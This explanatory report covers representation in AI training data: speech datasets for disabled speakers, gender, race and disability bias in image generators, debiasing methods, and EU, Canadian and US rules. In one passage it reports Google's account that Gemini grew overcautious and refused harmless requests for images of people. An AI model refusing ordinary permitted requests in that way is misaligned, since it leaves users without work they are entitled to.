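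Google's training set included at least 50 people who stutter, but Tobin and colleagues didn't report error rates for this group separately. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced in May that it was recruiting adults who stutter, with AImpower.org, and adults who are deaf or hard of hearing, with Gallaudet University. The current data package covers only the original five conditions, so researchers can't yet use it to measure how much recordings from these groups would help.

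### Costs to the people recorded

Seven hours of reading aloud is a lot to ask of somebody who finds speaking tiring. In *Challenges and practical guidelines for atypical speech data collection*, Yue, Barberis and colleagues (2025) describe similar burdens in seven other projects. In one, fatigue changed a speaker's pronunciation, and transcribers had to listen several times and ask the speaker what some passages meant. These checks made the transcripts much more accurate but took more of the speaker's time.

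Sharing recordings widely saves others from making new ones. Google can't publish the Euphonia recordings because participants didn't consent to that, so other developers have to find their own speakers. But sharing also gives dozens of organisations access to a person's voice. The Illinois project removes names from its files, but Yue and colleagues note that speech is inherently identifiable and hard to anonymise. A relative or colleague could recognise a participant's voice.

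Privacy laws prevent the project from enrolling residents of Illinois, Texas or Washington, so disabled people who live near the university that runs it can't take part.

Researchers have already used the recordings for more than transcription. *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice* (2025) used speech from 22 participants with ALS or cerebral palsy to explore whether a speech generator could recreate their voices. Someone losing the ability to speak might welcome a convincing copy of their voice, but a fraudster could also use it to impersonate them.

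Recordings can also reveal a person's health. Speech therapists have rated some of the project's recordings for features such as flat pitch and unclear consonants, and *Beyond Intelligibility* (2026) uses those ratings to train models to grade impairment. Callyope monitors mental health and cognitive symptoms through patients' speech. Such tools could help doctors follow a disease without repeated clinic visits, but they could also let an insurer or employer screen callers for signs of illness. The project's participants disclosed their diagnosis and agreed to share their recordings, whereas those callers would not have consented and might not yet know they were ill.

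## Image generators: changing the data or changing the prompt

A request for a picture of "a doctor" has no single right answer, unlike a recording in a speech test, which has a correct transcript. The image generator must choose the doctor's sex, age and skin colour because the user specified none of them. A developer who dislikes the pattern in these choices can change the training data, or keep the same model and edit the prompt before the model receives it.

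### How a safety filter removed women

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had prepared the data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To stop the model from producing graphic violence or sexual images, the company trained classifiers to find such images in the data and removed the ones they flagged. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false alarms. This filtering removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

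OpenAI tested the filter on an earlier generator, GLIDE, by training one copy on the full data and another, with the same settings, on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy's images showed more men than women, and almost all of the second copy's images showed men. Since only the data differed, this is good evidence that the filter caused the change, though OpenAI gave no counts and described only one model trained on each dataset.

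The company suggested that women may have appeared in more sexualised pictures than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased. It then counted words in the captions and found that the filter had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Like the block list that removed so many African American Language pages from C4, the filter unintentionally reduced a group's presence in the data.

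These percentages don't fully explain the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined total to 47.8%, which is 0.86/(0.86 + 0.94). Such a small shift seems unlikely to make female executives almost disappear. Perhaps the filter removed pictures of women far more often in some categories than in others, or perhaps the generator exaggerated a small imbalance, as text generators do at low temperatures.

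### Reweighting what was left

OpenAI's remedy was a form of reweighting, which it illustrated with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance.

Real pictures don't come sorted into the kinds that a filter affects, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the effect. It drew equal numbers of images from the full and the filtered datasets, and trained the classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. Each remaining image then got

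weight = P(full dataset | image) / P(filtered dataset | image).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

This is an indirect way to estimate an image's chance of surviving the filter. If a fraction s of one kind of picture survives, and a fraction S of all pictures survives, filtering multiplies that kind's share of the data by s/S, so its weight should be S/s. The table shows this calculation for the cats and dogs, where S is 37.5%.

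| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the full dataset | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of surviving the filter | 25% | 50% |
| Share of the filtered dataset | 33% | 67% |
| Classifier's probability of "full dataset" | 60% | 43% |
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Share after weighting | 50% | 50% |

OpenAI had to use a fairly simple classifier, one that could pick out broad kinds of picture without predicting exactly which pictures the filter would remove. A perfect classifier would have learned the filter's exact rule and given every remaining picture the same weight, since they had all passed that rule.

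After the company trained its filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, the model's outputs were much closer to the unfiltered copy's on the prompts where the company had found bias. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each differed from the original by only about 1%, in opposite directions.

The repair aimed to match the original dataset, rather than the real world or equal numbers of men and women. The unfiltered model already drew mostly male chief executives, and OpenAI left that problem for later work.

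### Adding words to the request

Retraining a generator is slow and expensive. A company can instead have a language model rewrite each request, so that "a doctor" becomes "a South Asian woman working as a doctor" for one user and "a Black man working as a doctor" for the next. Tian, Fan and colleagues note in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) that ChatGPT refines users' prompts for DALL·E 3, and that OpenAI has acknowledged taking steps to diversify the people in its pictures when a prompt doesn't describe them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* describes hidden instructions to ChatGPT that included rules against discriminatory images.

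Image generators respond very differently to prompts designed to change who appears. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, compared such prompts with ordinary ones. Google's Imagen 4.0 and the open model SDXL Turbo produced much more varied people, while DALL·E 3's images changed little. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another.

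### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using the Imagen 2 model. MobileSyrup reported that users soon found it depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse groups and some of America's Founding Fathers as non-white. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

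Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as sexually explicit pictures. Because its users live all over the world, it also wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A historical setting often determines what the people should look like, even if the request doesn't mention race.

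Raghavan gave a separate reason for the refusals, saying that over time the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. He wrote that Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, and that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

The training pictures are very unlikely to have caused the images of diverse Nazi soldiers, because photographs of the German army overwhelmingly show white men. The skew must have come from what Google did later. The training data is a more likely cause of the male chief executives, since OpenAI expected it to explain most of the imbalance in its unfiltered model.

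Developers can tell whether a skew comes from the training data or was added later by running the same prompts through the underlying model and the finished product. A skew that appears only in the product comes from its instructions or other added layers. Outsiders often can't run this test, but they can compare images of many subjects. A blanket instruction tends to add the same variety to all of them, whereas a skew from the data changes with the subject. The distinction is less clear if a developer tunes a model on extra examples, because those are training data too. Raghavan didn't say whether Google's tuning meant extra training, rewritten requests or both.

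OpenAI has since tested for errors like Gemini's, using prompts such as "the founding fathers". Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that the pictures showed the expected people 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o's image generator. A generator can therefore show more variety in general without adding it to every historical scene.

### What balancing the data fixed

OpenAI's reweighting undid the effect of a filter, whereas Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried to remove gender imbalances that were in the data from the start. They trained over 150 CLIP-type models. Models of this type score how well a caption fits an image and are used in many larger systems. The team dropped about 10% of the training examples, chosen so that men and women appeared equally often and neither was linked more strongly to particular occupations.

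This reduced the models' general tendency to favor one gender when labeling pictures that showed no evidence of either. The data used at the end of training had a large effect on this tendency, even when it made up only a tenth of the total. A developer can therefore correct the tendency late in training, but more training on skewed data could bring it back.

Links between gender and occupation were harder to weaken. They weakened gradually as more of the training used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. In one test, the researchers gave a model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had it choose which showed, say, a nurse. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between the model's chances of choosing each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one collection of faces, and from 38.2 to 33.7 on another. With a gap of 29.9 points, the model still chose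 one gender about 65% of the time.

Indirect links may explain why so much of the bias remained. Even if the data shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, a cockpit looks like machinery, and other pictures in the data may link machinery with men. The researchers also tried to break the links between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the general preference for one gender but made the occupational links harder to remove, probably because the algorithm couldn't meet so many requirements at once.

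Balancing made the models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, because the balanced data contained fewer people. With cleaner data and a newer design, both abilities improved slightly. The researchers didn't test image generators, where the effects may differ in size.

### Who appears in the pictures

OpenAI's 2025 tests used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4o's generator. The share of white people fell from 90% to 67%, and the share of Black people rose from zero to 19%. Although variety increased overall, the combined share of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people fell from 7% to 4%, and neither generator produced a measurable share of people with very dark skin.

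Image generators from different companies can have opposite defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested two commercial generators on four prompts that should mean much the same thing, 400 times each.

| Prompt | Men drawn by GPT Image 1.5 | Men drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
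| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Software classified about 96% of the people in pictures from both generators as white. That figure may be too high, because Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged about 5 on a ten-point skin-tone scale, well away from the light end. Men are unlikely to be nearly absent from pictures on the web, so tuning or instructions, as well as data, probably contributed to Gemini's skew toward women. Balestrio treated both systems as black boxes and so couldn't test this.

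Generators can also differ in how they depict each group, which counts of who appears don't measure. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, asked 27 generators for images of people in eight occupations. The prompts named a race or nationality but never mentioned looks. The researchers scored the faces with software trained on people's ratings of attractiveness. On both main measures, every generator's White faces scored higher on average than its Black and Nigerian ones.

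Such software could itself favour White faces, so the researchers scored photographs of real people too. On one measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standardised units in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. On the other, it was 0.38 and 0.74. The generators therefore seem to add to whatever bias the software has. But the scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, so they are better evidence of a consistent pattern than of its size.

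Adding "Nigerian" to a user's request would put more Nigerians in the pictures without changing how the generator draws them. A filter may again be part of the reason it draws them badly. Alvero and colleagues cite research showing that programs used to select attractive training images rate pictures of some groups higher than others. But Alvero and colleagues couldn't determine whether the data, the filtering, later tuning or model design was responsible.

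### How generators draw disabled people

Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, collected 119,680 pictures from 17 generators. All 17 mostly drew wheelchair users when the prompt said only "disabled". Pictures of blind people often included blindfolds, which sighted people wear to imitate blindness. This suggests misrepresentation by outsiders rather than a simple shortage of pictures, though the researchers didn't examine the training data.

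Older white women appeared 11.4 times as often in pictures of "disabled" people as in pictures whose prompts didn't mention disability, while young white women appeared only 0.31 times as often. Disability becomes more common with age. The 11.4 also partly reflects how rarely generators draw older women otherwise, since even a small increase produces a large ratio when the starting figure is low.

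According to figures that Lichtenberg and colleagues cite, 13.8% of American adults have a cognitive disability and 12.2% have a mobility disability. An accurate set of pictures would therefore include many people with no visible sign of disability, but a user who asked for a disabled person might think the generator had ignored the request. The benchmark left out cognitive disabilities for a similar reason. Other AI models did the labelling, and no disabled people served as judges.

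Tian and colleagues compared DALL·E 3 with Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model whose developers filtered its data much less. They scored how closely pictures of "a person with a disability" resembled pictures of specific disabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Generator | Mobility impairment | Blindness | Deafness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

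Both generators tended to show mobility impairment, though DALL·E 3 did so less strongly. For depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, DALL·E 3's pictures scored as less gloomy in automated analysis, but three human raters found them more negative in 66 of 93 comparisons. DALL·E 3 drew more detailed scenes, and detail can reinforce a stereotype as well as add realism. The two generators differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's safeguards.

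### What "a nurse" should look like

Whether an image generator counts as biased depends on the standard used to judge it. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) uses equal numbers of men and women as its standard, and finds significant departures from it in more than 110 of 120 combinations of model and profession. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) describes audits that instead compare pictures of surgeons with the real workforce.

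These standards conflict for nurses. Women are roughly 87% of registered nurses in the United States, according to recent federal labour statistics. The table shows what each policy would produce for a user who asks for four separate pictures of "a nurse".

| Policy | Women per 100 pictures | Chance that all four show women |
|---|---|---|
| Always draw the most common case | 100 | 100% |
| Match the US workforce | 87 | 57% |
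| Equal shares | 50 | 6% |

Making pictures of nurses match the workforce suits someone illustrating a report on American hospitals. But most users see only a few pictures, so more than half of those who asked for four would still see no men. If 2% of nurses belonged to some minority, 92% of users who asked for four pictures would see no one from that group. The workforce also differs between countries, and its present make-up partly reflects past barriers to entry.

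The argument for showing each group equally often is that pictures influence who people think can do a job. This rule is simple to apply to two genders, but for ethnicity the result depends on how many categories the company uses. For disability, the rule would make half of the nurses shown disabled, a far higher share than in any real hospital.

An image generator can handle the easy cases by following the user's request. Someone who asks for a male nurse should get one, and someone who asks for nurses at a military hospital in 1916 should get people who fit the period. Raghavan and OpenAI both take this view, and a US order on ideological neutrality in AI later criticized the kind of historical error Gemini made. But a prompt for "a nurse" doesn't specify a gender, so the company still has to choose a default.

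OpenAI says its figures don't imply a single correct balance, and that its choices may not match the population of any region. It hopes eventually to adapt pictures to the user's location. That would help a user in Lagos who keeps getting white nurses, but members of a local minority could see even fewer people like themselves.

A generator that draws several pictures at once could vary them deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues got more varied replies by asking a model to write four together. Showing one man among four nurses would somewhat overstate men's share of the profession, but every user would see that male nurses exist. This seems a better default than either strict rule when the request doesn't specify who to show, though it doesn't help someone who wants only one picture.

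Comparison with the real workforce also helps in judging extreme results. A generator that matched the workforce would draw 20 female nurses in a row only about 6% of the time. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of individuals, GPT-4o's generator drew a single gender in all 20 attempts for 54% of prompts. For newer versions, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how often the company's safeguards block prohibited images, but give no figures for gender, race or skin tone.

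## Laws and standards that ask for representative data

Developers adopted most of the remedies described so far voluntarily. Governments have also started to set requirements, and three official texts take very different approaches: Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, a Canadian accessibility standard, and a US executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy.

To compare these laws and standards, suppose a company sells a program, built on a language model, that scores job applicants' written answers from 0 to 100. The program learned from 20,000 past applications that managers had rated. The company suspects that the program underrates autistic applicants because the managers disliked blunt answers. Its next customers are a German bank, a Canadian bank and a US federal agency.

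### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers only the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Tech Jack Solutions lists employment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas, so the hiring tool would very probably be covered. Article 10 wouldn't cover a chatbot that people use to write birthday messages.

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training and testing a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place where the system will be used and the groups it will be used on. Applications from Britain alone, for example, might be a poor basis for judging applicants in Germany.

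The article sets no minimum share or number. Chasalow and Levy distinguish several meanings of "representative", and "enough from every group" seems to fit the article best, because the data has to be sufficient for the system's purpose. A sample that matches the population could still include too few autistic applicants, and the article doesn't require equal numbers.

Developers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or endanger people's health, safety or rights. They must then correct those biases and identify any gaps in the data. This duty matters because, as the medical experiments showed, balancing a dataset doesn't always close a performance gap.

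Another duty, to state what the data is supposed to measure, would be especially useful here. The company assumed that managers' ratings measure aptitude for the job. If the ratings partly reflect a preference for warm prose, adding more autistic applicants rated by the same managers would give the program the same prejudice.

None of these duties applies yet. The original deadline for systems like the hiring tool was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Lawmakers explained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late. Those standards could eventually make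 "sufficiently representative" more precise.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Checking whether a tool treats an ethnic group unfairly requires knowing who belongs to that group. But EU data protection law generally forbids companies from using data on ethnicity, health and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law. The hiring company faces the same problem because an autism diagnosis is health data. Sex and age aren't on the restricted list, so unfair treatment based on them is easier to check.

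The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as the German bank, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* sets out the conditions. The company must have no effective alternative, such as anonymised or artificially generated data. It has to secure the data, limit who can see it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. It must also record why it needed the data.

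According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such use remain allowed only when strictly necessary, and the final text kept that limit.

The permission already applies, so that developers can prepare for the duties that start in 2027. It doesn't require developers to check systems that aren't high-risk. If the developer of a general chatbot meets the conditions, it may use health data to test whether autistic users get worse answers, but Article 10 doesn't require it to.

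IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out that a developer may need data on ethnicity to build a non-discriminatory system, but having that data doesn't guarantee success.

### Canada's standard for disabled people

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) goes further than Article 10, but only for disabled people. Organisations that follow it must ensure that disabled people are neither underrepresented nor misrepresented in training data. They must also tune their systems to work comparably well for disabled people and report results for this group separately.

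The standard also treats better data as insufficient. It defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and it states that proportional representation can't remove this harm. This is the argument about averages made by Treviranus, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, which Treviranus directs, prepared the draft, according to the centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*.

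The remedy is to let people avoid the system. The Canadian bank would need a disabled applicant's informed consent before using the hiring tool, and would have to offer an alternative that is just as fast. Everyone affected can ask for a decision made without AI or one checked by a person, so an autistic applicant could choose a human decision without revealing a diagnosis.

But a human decision isn't necessarily fairer. The tool marks down blunt answers because managers did, and the same managers might read the application. To address this, the standard requires reviewers who understand disabled people's needs in the area concerned.

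The same data can be acceptable for one purpose and not another. The standard gives the example of a face-recognition dataset of 100,000 people, over 90% of them without disabilities. An airline could use this data in a system that helps staff check passports, provided a person can identify passengers without delay. But the data should not be used in a system that controls the entrance to a building and offers no other way in, because that system would lock out anyone it failed to recognise.

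The standard is voluntary and binds only organisations that choose to follow it or accept it in a contract. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend its standards to the responsible minister but can't enforce them, and Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence* concludes that no other Canadian authority can enforce this one either. The committee avoided precise technical thresholds because disabled people's needs vary and AI changes quickly. This makes the standard adaptable, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether a bank had met it.

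### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), addresses the opposite worry, that developers distort a model's outputs to change how groups appear in them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology that displaces truth. Its definition of DEI in AI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, which matches the Gemini episode.

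The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Trump argued that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy for an ideological agenda.

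That argument is strong for Vikings, because historians know roughly who they were. It is weaker for an open request such as "a nurse", where keeping the default from the training data is as much a choice as changing it. The order applies its neutrality rule to *intentional* judgements, so a skew that nobody intended can fall outside it. A developer who deliberately corrects the skew has more to justify, although improving accuracy would be a good defence.

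The order sets no rule about any group's share of the training data. For instance, it does not forbid developers from collecting more speech from people with Parkinson's disease, and doing so makes a speech recogniser more accurate.

### How agencies apply the order

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to comply in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance repeated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

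Sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, documents that summarise the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency can also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. Hickok (2026), who served on the committee for the Canadian standard, criticises this reliance on sellers' self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

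Agencies have since written these rules into their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a clause that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final version became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. It drops most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

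Critics welcomed the cuts but had reservations. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but fears that officials could call any content they dislike ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political pressure on sellers but doesn't eliminate it.

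The Pentagon followed with a memo on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory but staff can adapt the model contract language to each purchase.

The table shows how the three texts would treat changes that the hiring company might make.

| Possible change | EU Article 10 | Canadian standard | US order and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
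| Add applications from autistic people | Needed if their absence is a relevant gap | Needed if they are underrepresented | Not required or forbidden |
| Measure errors for autistic applicants | Part of the duty to look for bias, from December 2027 | Required for disabled people, with published or reported results | An agency may ask for bias test results |
| Offer a decision without AI | Not covered | Required | Not covered |
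| Secretly add points to women's scores | Could itself be unlawful discrimination | Not covered, unless it harms disabled people | Likely to count as a fault |

An American agency can also ask a seller which changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. If the seller retrained its tool to satisfy Article 10, it might have to explain the retraining to the agency. A change that made the tool more accurate for autistic applicants should be easy to defend under the truthfulness principle, but one that only equalised average scores might not be.

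### Checking a group nobody recorded

Both Article 10 and the Canadian standard depend on measurements that are hard to make for small groups. The hiring company has 20,000 applications but no record of which applicants are autistic. It could ask new applicants, but many people won't disclose a diagnosis to a possible employer, and those who do may write differently from those who don't.

Guessing is worse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 new applicants are autistic, and the tool wrongly rejects 20% of them and 10% of everyone else. The company uses software that guesses who is autistic from their writing. Optimistically, it identifies 90% of the autistic applicants and wrongly flags only 5% of the others. It therefore flags 180 autistic people and 490 who aren't. The error rate for the flagged group is

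(180 × 20% + 490 × 10%) / 670 = 12.7%,

compared with about 10% for everyone else. A real gap of 10 percentage points now looks like one of less than 3.

Even when the company knows who belongs to the group, a small sample gives an uncertain result. The usual approximate margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured error rate and n is the number of people tested. If the tool makes mistakes on 5 of 50 autistic applicants, p is 10% and the margin is about 8 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2% to 18%. A more exact method for small samples gives about 3% to 22%. If the error rate for other applicants is 5%, the company can't tell whether the tool treats autistic applicants equally well or makes three times as many mistakes on them.

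| Group members tested | Plausible range for a measured 10% error rate | Applicants needed if the group is 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 2,500 |
| 200 | 5.8% to 14.2% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 50,000 |
| 5,000 | 9.2% to 10.8% | 250,000 |

Cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many people.

Overlapping groups make this harder. Dividing people by two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and whether they have a disability produces 80 combinations. If 2% of 10,000 applicants are autistic, 5% are Black and half are women, and these traits are unrelated, only about five applicants are Black autistic women. A tool that wrongly rejects 30% of such applicants would have about a one in six chance of wrongly rejecting none of those five.

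Companies could pool their results, but Article 4a doesn't let them share the sensitive data itself. They must also delete the data, so they may have to collect new data when they next update their models.

A better option may be to pay autistic volunteers to complete sample applications, much as the Speech Accessibility Project pays people for recordings. The company could then test as many people as it can afford, with their consent. It could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in how blunt they are. This needs no personal data and tests the suspected cause directly, but it would miss any problem the company hadn't thought of.

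### What documentation reveals

Dataset documentation describes where the data came from, when and how the developer collected it, what they filtered out, and who labelled it. For the hiring tool, it might show that all the applications came from Britain and that 12 managers rated them. A German bank could see from this that the data doesn't match its applicants, and ask how the managers decided their ratings.

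Documentation of training data can't include facts that nobody recorded, such as how many applicants were autistic. It also can't show whether a larger share of autistic applicants in the data would improve the model's results for them. A buyer needs test results for that, preferably with the number of people in each group, because an error rate of 10% is much less reliable when measured on 50 people than on 5,000.

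Most leading developers disclose much less than this. Olmo, whose training text is public, is an exception. Commercial developers generally name broad kinds of source, such as public web pages, licensed material and paid contractors' work, without giving the proportions. OMB notes that sellers rarely produce separate summaries of the model, the system and the data, and Islam and Zaman found similar gaps when they audited the documentation of downloadable models.

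This secrecy limits organisations that buy or build on these models. The Canadian standard requires organisations to tell people what data went into a system, including the data originally used to train the underlying model. If the hiring company built its tool on a commercial language model, it may not know what that data was. OMB acknowledges that agencies buying through resellers face the same difficulty, since the information they get depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate.

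Fuller disclosure puts the privacy of people in small groups at risk. Accessibility Standards Canada warns that data about disabled people is often distinctive enough to identify them. For example, if a bank reported that its tool had rejected two of three deafblind applicants, the applicants' colleagues might well know who they were.
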